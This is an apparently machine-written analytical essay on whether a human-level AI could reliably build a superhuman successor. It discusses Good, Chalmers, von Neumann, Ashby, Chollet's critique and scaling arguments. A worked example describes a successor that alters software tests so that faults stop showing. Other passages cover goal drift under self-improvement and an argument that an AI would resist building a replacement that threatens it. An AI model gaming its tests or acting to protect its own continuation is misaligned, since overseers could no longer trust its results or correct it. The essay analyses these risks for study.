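# Whether a human-level AI could reliably build a superhuman AI

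## The claim that human-level AI could build superhuman AI, and the objection to it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then helps make a better one again. Many forecasts of superhuman AI, meaning AI clearly more able than the best people across nearly all intellectual work, assume that this process will take off once machines are about as good as people at designing machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. If the chain did not slow down, it would produce an intelligence explosion. Critics doubt the first step, that a system no cleverer than the people who made it could be counted on to make something cleverer than all of them.

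The term "recursive self-improvement" has come to cover much weaker claims than it once did. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison describes it as AI systems helping to train their successors (Willison 2026, *4 posts tagged "recursive-self-improvement"*). A system could do that while people still supply the ideas and judge the results.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's three steps

The statistician I. J. Good gave the claim its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the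 last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote him often drop this condition.

Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), is more explicit about how the loop would start. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby for many times the money, and then a baby Newton for a little more. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that the date would be 1978. The builder in this essay is roughly a Newton and has to make the first step up by itself, whereas the builder in the later article already far surpasses every human being.

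The philosopher David Chalmers separated these steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow.
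3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. He added the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Good's reasoning supports the move from AI+ to AI++. Suppose a builder has made a system significantly cleverer than itself. If cleverer systems are correspondingly better designers (an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis), the new system can make something its builder could not have made, and the process can repeat. But this reasoning applies only after a builder has made something cleverer than itself, which has not happened at the move from AI to AI+. People have made only an equal, and that equal now has to do what they have not yet done.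 *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) points out that if people can create an intellect equal to their own, that intellect can presumably do the same, but it does not follow that either can go on improving without limit.

Chalmers filled the gap with a separate argument, that people will probably arrive at AI by an extendible method, meaning one that yields more intelligent systems when improved. He also noted that an opponent could reply that people's capacity to create intelligence might have limits, and that those limits might lie at just the human level. He found this not very plausible, and it isn't if the limits lie there only by coincidence. The self-improvement objection is an attempt to give reasons why they would lie there.

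### The objection

Call the system that does the designing or training the builder, and the new system that results the successor. The objection then has this form:

1. To build a superhuman successor reliably, a builder must (a) find a better design, (b) tell that it is better, and (c) give the successor the intended goal.
2. A human-level builder cannot be relied on for one or more of (a), (b) and (c).
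3. So a human-level builder cannot reliably build a superhuman successor.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender has to reject one of them. An objector needs to find only one necessary task that a human-level builder can't reliably do, while a defender must show either that the builder can manage all three or that one of them is unnecessary. However, the argument applies equally to human engineers, so anyone who fully accepts it should also doubt that humans could reliably build superhuman AI by their own efforts.

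A builder that rarely finds better designs can make up for it by trying more often, but only if it can tell which designs are better. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate design in twenty is better than the builder. If the builder can always tell which, then after sixty tries it has about a 95 per cent chance of having at least one better design. Now suppose its test passes every good design and also one bad design in ten. Out of 1,000 candidates, the test passes all 50 good designs and 95 bad ones, so about two in three of the designs the builder accepts are failures. More tries don't solve this, because they also bring in more bad designs that the builder fails to notice.

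AI researchers had a version of the worry long before anyone wrote it out as premises. Hall reports that decades of attempts to write a program that keeps improving itself had each stalled at a disappointingly low level, and that many in the field had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". In 2010, Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* set out the argument that an advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably improve itself explosively and end badly for people. Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI, granted that the reasoning made sense but rejected its premises. In a comment from about the same time, he doubted that the first human-level systems would raise themselves to massively greater intelligence, because they wouldn't be smart enough to do it.

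Around then, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, were arguing about task (b). One commenter held that no intelligence could easily verify the workings of another a whole level above it, where a level is something like the gap between chimpanzees and people. The commenter argued that a rational system would need to estimate the value of such a successor before building it, and would not even know where in the space of possible designs to look. But the commenter conceded that a builder can find small improvements and test them by experiment. If enough small improvements add up to a level, the builder never has to judge a mind far above its own. The commenter's only answer to this was that it isn't clear they do add up.

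A different objection, easily confused with this one, concerns motive. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than people assume, even if it is technically easy, because an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original much as it would threaten people. Good suggested in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In Chalmers's terms, this lack of motive is a defeater. It leaves open whether a willing builder would succeed.

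### How developers make a modern AI

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing out its reasoning step by step. They start with a neural network, in effect an enormous formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, which are random at first. They give it an example, such as the opening words of a sentence, and it predicts the next word. A scoring rule measures how far the prediction was from the actual next word. The computer then uses calculus to work out which way a small change to each number would improve the score, and makes all the changes together. After training on trillions of words, the network can write competently about most things that people write about. Developers then train it further on other scores, such as whether a program runs, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether human raters or another model prefer a reply. Nobody specifies how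 the network should reach a good score, and nobody can simply read its reasoning off the numbers afterwards.

Good partly anticipated this. He compared training a machine to training a baby, through demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement. In a note, he wrote that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

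Training makes task (a), finding a better design, easier. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had objected that designing a greater-than-human intelligence would take complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered in his later *The Singularity: A Reply* that machine learning and artificial evolution can take a route quite unlike human thought, so a builder need not understand itself first. That seems right. A builder still has to choose the network, the data and the score, and it can choose badly, but it does not have to work out a superhuman train of thought in advance.

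The prospects for the other two tasks are more mixed. A builder that cannot read its successor's reasoning has to judge the successor largely by its behavior. The successor's goal, if it has one, will be whatever training instils, which may differ from what the builder intended when it chose the score.

### Two meanings of "reliably"

The claim that a builder reliably makes a better successor may mean that the successor is more able, or that it does what the builder intended. A successor could easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

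Suppose a human-level AI has the job of making a better repairer of faulty software. It trains a successor and scores it on the share of programs that pass their tests afterwards. The builder itself can repair 60 faulty programs in 100. The successor properly repairs 85, and in 10 of the other 15 it alters the test so that the fault no longer shows. As a matter of ability this is a clear success, 85 against 60. As a matter of intention it is a failure, because the builder wanted working software and has made a system that goes after passed tests. If the builder looks only at the score, it sees 95 and accepts the successor. That is an undetected failure: the builder takes on a successor that is not better or, as here, does not have the intended goal. (The opposite case is duller. A builder that copies itself exactly keeps its goal and gains no ability.)

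Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend (AI alignment), took up the second meaning in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the site Arbital. He described the problem as building an agent that is willing to modify itself and will very probably still pursue the same goal afterwards. The danger is a bug that subtly changes what a program optimises while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended. Christiano was fairly relaxed about this. He argued that this is a very specific kind of bug, and probably much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions of a system can also monitor later ones. And a human-level AI would be as good as people at judging whether a system is reliable, so people could hand the problem over to it.

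His argument starts from an agent that already shares its makers' values and estimates things as well as they do. If such an agent exists, handing it the problem loses nothing. But an objector doubts whether people's own estimates are good enough when they are estimating something cleverer than themselves. A builder that is exactly as good as people at this would have the same weakness.

### Impossible, unreliable or slow

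Critics differ in how much they claim, and the strongest claim is that a human-level AI could never build a superhuman one. Selmer Bringsjord, one of Chalmers's respondents, argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computing machine can never create a machine of a more powerful class. Chalmers replied that a superhuman mind need not belong to a more powerful class. If human brains are ordinary computing machines in this sense, then so are the brains of mice, apes and Einstein, so intelligence can vary widely within the class, and nobody has shown that humans are near the top of the range. Evolution also counts against the strongest claim, because it produced human intelligence without having any intelligence or foresight. A maker therefore does not, in general, have to be as intelligent as what it makes.

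A more defensible conclusion is that a human-level builder might succeed but nobody could count on it. The LessWrong post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* makes an argument of this kind, that real novelty comes largely from luck and a large gain in intelligence would take real novelty. It also questions whether any level of intelligence can handle its own complexity, given that many people cannot handle the complexity of a worm's brain. The need for luck is a serious obstacle unless the builder can make many attempts and recognise when one has succeeded.

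The mildest conclusion is that a human-level AI could build a superhuman one, but only slowly. Another post on the forum, *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, proposed as a general rule that each doubling of resources yields about the same gain in capability. Its author found half a megabyte of extra memory in a 1980s home computer about as useful as 2,048 megabytes in a later one, and each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points to a chess program. If AI design follows that rule, steady progress requires ever larger inputs. A commenter replied with the example of RSA-129, a long number that cryptographers had published as a factoring challenge. Estimates that allowed for steadily faster computers still put the time needed at hundreds of years or more, but new algorithms made it possible to factor the number far sooner. Better ideas can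 therefore bring faster progress than the rule predicts, though nobody can predict when they will come.

Caution also slows progress. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay pointed out that at every stage, a builder can reduce the chance of error by spending more time verifying a successor. Christiano noted that, as a result, careful builders may hold back from risky changes while competitors move faster and let their systems' values drift.

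How much a slow process would matter depends on what one hoped or feared from a fast one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity (here the general intelligence of artificial agents), a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will bring a discontinuity in human history. Slowness counts against the claim of acceleration, but not against the eventual arrival of superhuman AI. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the hypothesis and argues that the weak one is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Showing only that the strong version fails may therefore be less reassuring than it seems.

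### How rough a label "human-level" is

For self-improvement, the relevant AI is one about as good at designing AI systems as a skilled person. Chalmers set the bar for AI at the average human, which is too low because the average human cannot design an AI system. Hall suggested that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and wondered whether a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would rapidly improve itself. The need for design skill does not depend on IQ being a good measure of machines.

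Even that treats ability as a single quantity, and AI systems have very uneven abilities. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself and defeated earlier versions that had beaten the best human players, but it could do nothing else. General-purpose models are uneven in a less extreme way. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, written some time after November 2025, described models that had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and could process a stack of books faster than any person. The same models lagged in flexible reasoning and relied on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes counted as progress. The remarks on reasoning have dated quickly. The reliance on people to decide what counts as progress is directly relevant to task (b), because a system could be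 far above human level at proposing new designs while still below it at judging them.

Chalmers gave a version of the argument that does not rely on a single scale of intelligence. It requires some capacity, such as programming ability, that makes systems with more of it better at creating systems with even more of it. That capacity must also correlate with the abilities people care about, and he warned that correlations found among humans might not hold among machines.

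Both sides can appeal to the fact that an AI system's skills are uneven. A defender can argue that when a system's weakest relevant skill reaches human level, its other skills will be well past it, so the first fully "human-level" builder will be much better than a human one. An objector can answer that the weakest skill limits how well a system performs a chain of tasks, and that a builder with superhuman search and mediocre judgement will mostly use its speed to produce many designs that it cannot properly assess.

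## Whether a maker can produce something more capable than itself

The most general reason to doubt that a builder could find a design better than its own is the old idea that a product can't contain more design than its maker put into it. If that is right, the builder would fail at task (a), and there is no need to ask how it would test its successor or give it a goal.

The Argument from Design, a traditional argument for the existence of God, depends on the principle that a maker cannot produce something more capable than itself. According to the argument, living things show intricate design, blind matter has none to give them, and so something with at least as much design must have made them. Ada Lovelace applied a version of the principle to machines in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. She wrote that the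 engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Tools exceed their makers in some ways. A crane lifts more than the engineers who built it, but a defender of the principle will say that the crane is only stronger, and that the engineers understood everything it does. Chess programs are harder to explain this way. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) explained how a computer could play a fair game of chess, and accepted that it might well beat the person who designed its program. Computers have now been beating their programmers at chess for decades, so the principle is false as a rule about performance. It is less clear where the extra ability comes from, if the programmer never had it. Two answers from around 1950 still explain most of it.

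### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that two opposite claims can each seem obvious. The example of factories suggests that a maker must be more complex than its product, since a machine tool appears to need a full description of the part as well as the means of making it. Living things suggest the opposite, because organisms make others as complicated as themselves and have produced far more complicated ones over many generations.

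To find out which claim holds for machines, von Neumann imagined one floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts: girders, switches, sensors, muscle-like pieces that contract, and devices for joining and cutting. The machine carries a description of something to build, coded as a long chain of parts that works like a punched tape. It also has three components:

- The constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts around it, using up the description as it goes.
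- The copier takes any description and makes two copies of it, using up the original.
- The controller runs the other two in order. It has the copier duplicate the description and the constructor build from one of the copies, then attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts it loose.

If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the result is a second machine of the same kind, carrying its own description and able to repeat the process. This isn't circular, because von Neumann defined all three components to work on any description before he gave them this one.

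Von Neumann's machine has to use the tape in two ways because a description can't contain a complete description of itself. It would also need to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. The machine avoids this by following the tape once as instructions and copying it once without interpreting it. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, points out that living cells do the same, translating genes into proteins and separately copying the DNA, and that von Neumann devised the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

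A machine can build a child more complicated than itself if its tape also describes a fourth component, D, which can be anything. A parent that lacks D but carries a tape describing all four components will produce a child that has D. The tape can also change at random. If the change falls in the part that describes D, the child gets an altered D and the altered tape, and passes both on. If it falls in the part that describes the constructor, copier or controller, the child usually can't reproduce. Damage to D itself, rather than to its description, isn't passed on.

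Von Neumann concluded that a machine needs some minimum number of parts before it can make anything as complex as itself. Above that threshold, it can store and follow a description of any machine, including itself and more complicated ones. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions for the kind of parts he had in mind, but admitted he had no good estimate. He also thought that above the threshold the process could become explosive, with each machine making others more complex and more capable than itself.

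Strictly speaking, the old principle can still hold for the child with the extra component, because the description of D was on the tape all along, and von Neumann accepted that a description is as complex as the thing it describes. But his machine changes where the design has to be. It can be on a tape that the parent copies and follows without understanding, and new design can get onto the tape without anyone having thought of it. For software, copying and construction are hardly a problem, because any ordinary computer can blindly copy a file and run whatever program it contains. A builder that is itself a program therefore already has the constructor and the copier, but still needs a better description to give them.

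Most random changes to the tape of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine do harm, and the machine has no component that favours the useful ones. A more complex child is also not necessarily a more capable one. If a change adds a thousand useless girders, the child has more parts but is no better at anything. Von Neumann wanted to measure how much a machine could do, but he had no way to do so and counted parts instead. When he later listed the main questions about such machines, he expected to prove that they could build one another and reproduce. He was more guarded about whether they could evolve into more efficient types, because he thought efficiency first had to be clearly defined.

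Rocha argues that von Neumann's main aim was to find the minimum conditions for evolution by natural selection, not for self-reproduction, which crystals manage without becoming more complex. That would explain the extra component D. It also implies that complexity turns into ability only if some filter keeps the useful changes and discards the rest.

### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), put a filter of this kind inside the machine. In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, he answered yes, provided that the designer arranges for the machine to learn from its own experience. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a later collection of his papers, reconciles this with the old principle by explaining that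 the machine's true designer is its builder together with the environment that sends it information. We can keep the principle if we count the environment as a co-designer, but it is then no obstacle to a builder that has an environment to learn from.

The same chapter reprints Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which describes the mechanism. Ashby considered the objection that a machine selects only what its designer made it to select, so it "can do no more than he can". He compared this to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine can put out more work than a man puts in. The engineer was right that energy is conserved, but a stoker can keep a whole factory running because the work happens in two stages. He spends a little energy lifting coal into the furnace, and the coal releases much more.

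Selection can also work in two stages, with a small choice leading to a larger one. Someone who knows only two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green has chosen between two options, which takes one bit of information. A secretary who then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 entries has selected one out of 50,000, which takes about 15.6 bits. Similarly, a gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates out the stones, and a director appoints a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff.

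Ashby thought that intelligence consisted mainly of selection, because ideas are easy to generate. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 13 symbols, and with 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules are read as a code, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles the equation isn't a mathematician, because the child would just as happily end it with a 2. A designer can therefore connect a source of random variation to a test and run the machine until something passes.

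Ashby had built a device on this plan, the Homeostat. It consisted of four interconnected boxes and took its internal settings from a table of random numbers, changing them until four needles came to rest at their central positions. The table supplied about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby hadn't worked out in advance which would succeed.

An invented example shows how such a search could produce a program that beats its designer at chess. Suppose a middling player writes a program that judges positions by ten features, such as king safety, and gives each feature a weight from 0 to 9. There are ten billion possible sets of weights, and the designer has no idea which is best. He starts with every weight at 5. The machine then changes one weight, plays the new version against the old for enough games to show which is stronger, and keeps the winner. Trying the nine other values for each of the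 ten weights takes 90 matches. If the best value of each weight doesn't depend on the others, those matches find the best of the ten billion programs. At a minute a match, they take an hour and a half, while trying every set would take about 19,000 years.

The designer supplied the features, the variation and the rule that the winner stays, but the ten winning digits came from the results of the games. He could not have named them beforehand, and he might not recognise them as good if he saw them.

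Real weights do interact, so a search like this would probably find a good program and miss the best one. It also can't discover a feature the designer left off the list. A longer list would help, but widening a search can make it hopelessly slow. Ashby gave the example of a problem with 1,000 settings, each with 100 possible values. That makes 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing one a second would take a number of years nearly 2,000 digits long. A device that tested a million every microsecond would shorten that number by only 12 digits. But if the machine can find the right value for each setting separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one a second. In the best case, where each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, fewer than 6,700 answers would be enough.

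Where a problem falls between these extremes depends on its structure. Search is easier if the problem breaks into parts, if earlier problems of the same kind have shown where solutions tend to lie, or if small changes in a design make small changes in how well it works, so that the searcher can tell whether it is getting closer. Ashby noted that chess is harder to search this last way, because moving a rook one square can transform the value of a position. Training a neural network is much easier, because calculus avoids nearly all of the blind search that would otherwise make Ashby's method impractical. Choosing the network and the data is a rougher search, with less to guide it.

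So a builder can produce a successor it couldn't have invented, provided it has a source of variation, a search that is not hopelessly long, and a way to recognise success. Most of the difficulty is then in recognising success. The chess designer can do this easily because the rules determine who won. If he instead watches the games and keeps whichever version makes the moves he likes better, he may still get a program that beats him, since people can often recognise a good move that they would have missed, and a program doesn't get tired. But where his judgement of moves is wrong, the search will reproduce the error.

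Ashby hoped to use such machines on social problems, where recognising success is harder still. His example of a test was whether a society had fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. As his method requires, these criteria can be written down without knowing how to meet them, but a police state could conceivably meet them too.

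### Chollet's argument from human history

Chess programs and Homeostats are narrow things, and a critic may accept everything so far and still doubt that anyone could make a greater general intelligence. François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, argued in this way in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He appealed to the historical record, and Mind Matters (2018) quotes the central passage. Put as steps, the argument is:

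1. Of the billions of people who have lived, none has designed an intelligence greater than their own.
2. So a single human intelligence, in a single lifetime, cannot do it.
3. Civilisation might do it, using the knowledge and tools that countless people have built up over thousands of years.
4. An AI, even a superhuman one, would be in the position of a single person, as one contributor to civilisation among many.
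5. So no AI will design an AI greater than itself.

Chollet was not denying that superhuman AI will exist. He expected civilisation as a whole to create it, perhaps over centuries. His claim was about what any single mind can do, whether human or artificial. (He also argued that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and progress roughly linearly, which is a separate claim about speed.)

Mind Matters drew a stronger conclusion from the passage, asking why anyone should think that people who cannot design an intelligence can design a machine that can. This applies the old principle one step earlier, to the people who build the designing machine. Ashby's chess player is a counterexample, since a designer who could never have written the best program can still build a machine that finds it.

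The move from step 1 to step 2 is weak. Chollet treated billions of lives as billions of trials, but nearly all of those people lived before there were computers, and only a tiny fraction of the rest have tried to build an AI. In 1900 the same reasoning would have shown that nobody could build an aeroplane. Chollet could answer that the aeroplane was also civilisation's work, because the Wright brothers didn't invent the petrol engine or the bicycle chain. That is true, but it reduces step 2 to the claim that nobody does such things without inherited knowledge and tools, which an AI builder would also have.

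Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the most detailed response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017. He tried to show only that these arguments fail to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen. One of his standard checks is to ask whether an argument against superhuman intelligence would also show that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzees have not built rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that no human can walk on the Moon.

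Chollet held that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", so perhaps people reached the Moon because of their culture. But chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned engineering. Culture adds a great deal to the abilities of a brain that can use it, but how much it adds depends on the brain.

Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional control over the world, which they mostly don't. Yudkowsky replied that people are too alike for us to learn much about the limits of minds by comparing them, just as we would learn little about the limits of vehicles by comparing cars of one model. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and he could not have had a complex mental ability that everybody else lacked. Suppose such an ability needs ten genetic parts,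 and half the population carries each of them. Only about one person in a thousand (½ to the tenth power) will have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex machinery therefore tends to be common to a whole species, and people differ mainly in its size and condition.

This is convincing about what minds in general can do, and it undermines step 4 when the AI is already superhuman. It helps much less with a human-level builder, which by definition falls inside the narrow human range. If nobody in that range can do the job alone, it is fair to ask why this builder could. A defender needs to point to some other difference between the builder and a lone person.

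Yudkowsky gives the example of Kasparov against the World. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Thousands of brains did not add up to one slightly better brain, presumably because people can share so little of their thinking. If civilisation combines its members' efforts this poorly, an AI may be able to match its output with much less than its total brainpower. But Kasparov had studied chess knowledge accumulated over several centuries, so although his win is evidence that a maker may not need a crowd, it doesn't show that a maker could do without inherited knowledge.

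Yudkowsky also asked what general rule would support Chollet's conclusion. The obvious candidate is that no single agent can go much further on any problem than civilisation has gone with a lot of effort. Deep Blue in chess and AlphaGo Zero in Go were already counterexamples, so Chollet would need to explain why designing AI is different. A possible reason is that chess and Go have a perfect test of success, whereas much of what people want from an AI does not. That would be a serious reply, but his argument would then be a version of task (b), telling whether a design is better, and the historical record of lone inventors would no longer support it.

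### Whether "greater" intelligence means anything

Chollet also made a more radical argument. He denied that general intelligence exists, in which case one mind can be greater than another only at a particular task. In support he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is correct, but the average includes worlds with no patterns. A participant in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objected that it doesn't matter whether a superhuman machine would be helpless in a purely random universe, because it only has to outperform people in this one.

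Yudkowsky made the point exact with coin tosses. One very narrow method always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal if the coin really does land heads 73 per cent of the time, and poor for most other coins. A more general method is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this probability of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at one half before any tosses, five sixths after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Its estimate soon gets close to the coin's true bias, whatever that is. After a couple of hundred tosses, it therefore does about as well as the narrow method on the coin that suits the narrow method best, and far better on the others. But if the sequence alternates between heads and tails for ever, starting with heads, Laplace's rule never gives the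 correct outcome a probability above one half, whereas a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every toss.

None of these predictors is best in every possible world, but in a world with patterns, a person can learn more kinds of sequence than Laplace's rule can, and Laplace's rule can learn more than a fixed guess. Comparing a builder with its successor requires only this kind of ordering. The ordering does not rank every pair of minds, and two systems with very uneven skills may not be comparable. But a successor can be more general than its builder without being good at everything.

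### What remains of the civilisation premise

The part of Chollet's argument that holds up best is the premise that inventors depend on civilisation. Florent Crivello replied in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that individuals are the ones who push things forward. Both claims can be true, since civilisation supplies knowledge and tools, and particular people add to them. An AI building a more capable one also only has to add to what exists, and it can start from the methods used to build it.

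The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, agreed with Chollet that it usually takes more than intelligence to change the course of history. He gave the example of William James Sidis, a prodigy who achieved little. But he disagreed about the pace of science, which he thought was accelerating because scientists use their results to get further results. Physicists use computer simulations, for instance, and engineers use quantum physics to build computers. He added that simulating a population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if the simulation had more people and ran faster.

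This observation does more damage to step 4 than the comparison with chimpanzees does, because it needs no superhuman mind at all. A person gets one brain and one lifetime, and starts out knowing nothing. A human-level AI can run as many copies and start with much of what civilisation has written down, so the failure of any single person to design a greater intelligence says little about what it could do. (Barak himself did not expect progress to come from simulated people. He expected it to come from using tools to make better tools, and he thought it unhelpful to treat computer systems as a new species.)

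Chollet's premise still constrains the builder, which needs computers, data and experiments, just as scientists need laboratories as well as libraries. Ashby's opposing argument supports the same point, since his chess player got its extra skill from the results of games. A builder with nothing to learn from would struggle to exceed itself, however many copies of it there were. That makes the builder's access to resources important, but it doesn't show that its successor can't be better than it is.

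Chollet does not appear to have withdrawn the argument. In a later podcast interview he repeated its underlying idea, that intelligence arises from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, and is not a property of a brain alone. By March 2026, when he appeared on the Lightcone podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), he was pursuing artificial general intelligence himself, trying to work out what intelligence is and build it from first principles instead of scaling up existing methods. That is consistent with the 2017 essay, which allowed that people working together might build a machine more intelligent than any one of them.

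## Scale, speed, copies and self-training as routes past human level

Chollet is going back to first principles, betting that more of the existing methods won't be enough. Many people who expect superhuman AI bet the opposite. If using more of the method that produced a human-level system gives a better one, the builder can manage task (a), finding a better design, without a deep new idea.

### Extendible methods

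Chalmers defined an extendible method as one that is easy to improve, so if people reach human-level AI with an extendible method, they will soon be able to make something more intelligent. The only doubt is therefore whether the method will be extendible.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence probably can't be extended to create superhuman intelligence. Human reproduction is one example, and Chalmers pointed out that getting better at it would not turn our babies into geniuses. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain neuron by neuron on a computer, is also doubtful, because a perfect simulation of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary mind. He thought that programming, machine learning and simulated evolution were better candidates. Nearly every program can be improved, and people can refine a learning procedure or run it for longer.

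At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. If we taught someone to be a better teacher than anyone alive, this superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answered that no simple extension of teacher training obviously produces a superteacher, and that the brain's capacity may limit what teaching can do. Unlike teachers, who can't enlarge a student's brain, developers can make a neural network larger.

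The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) argues that extendible methods depend on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think this conjecture is false. But Chalmers's argument needs only a small, finite extension to get from AI to AI+, so a limit matters here only if it is close to human level. He also expected the resulting systems to come up with new methods of their own.

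The ceiling on AI might lie near human level if people were already near the top of the range of possible intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a world consisting only of noughts and crosses. Perfect play is easy to learn there, and nothing can play better, however fast it thinks. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer is likely ever to reach it, so players can keep improving. Hutter couldn't rule out that people are near the limit in the real world, but he doubted it and saw no good argument for it.

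### Scale

Neural network training looks scalable because developers can enlarge the network, give it more data and train it for longer. A larger network can represent more complicated patterns.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero by having it play against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two training runs that used the same method and started from random play. After three days of the first run, the program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. For the second run, the team doubled the network's depth and trained it for 40 days. That program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a much stronger opponent that had beaten top professionals 60–0.

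"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" reports how much design changes raised a Go program's Elo rating, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. With the training data held fixed, a newer type of network added more than 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. The newer type had already been invented for image recognition. A human-level AI could plausibly find many improvements of this sort.

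A bigger network is only better at whatever the score rewards, though. A language model that perfectly predicted mediocre writing would produce mediocre writing. Silver and colleagues saw something similar in Go when they trained a second network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train.

Predicting a text can still require more ability than its writer had. For example, a medical case report may list a patient's symptoms and reveal the cause of death at the end. The doctor wrote the ending after seeing the autopsy, but a network that predicts it has to make the diagnosis from the symptoms. Scale alone could therefore take a predictor past human level at some tasks. It doesn't help where the text contains only people's mistaken opinions, because a better predictor would just reproduce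 the mistakes more accurately.

Extra computing power also helps only if the method can use it. Hutter noted that, with enough computing power, some methods reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems but tend to level off below it on more realistic ones, which usually involve learning. The whole process slows if the gains shrink quickly as computing power increases, but an AI builder needs only enough gain to make the next system better than itself.

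### Speed

A computer might run a human-level mind much faster than a brain does. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and Goertzel pointed out that neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond and that electronics can signal far faster. They took a thousandfold speed-up as a conservative figure. At that rate, such a mind would do 2.7 years of thinking in a day and a 40-year research career's worth in about two weeks.

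Faster thinking doesn't automatically speed up experiments. Suppose a project takes ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for results. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the thinking to about seven hours but leaves the waiting unchanged, so the whole project goes only about six times faster. In AI research, much of the waiting is for training runs. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would seem to last about 110 years to a researcher thinking a thousand times faster than a person.

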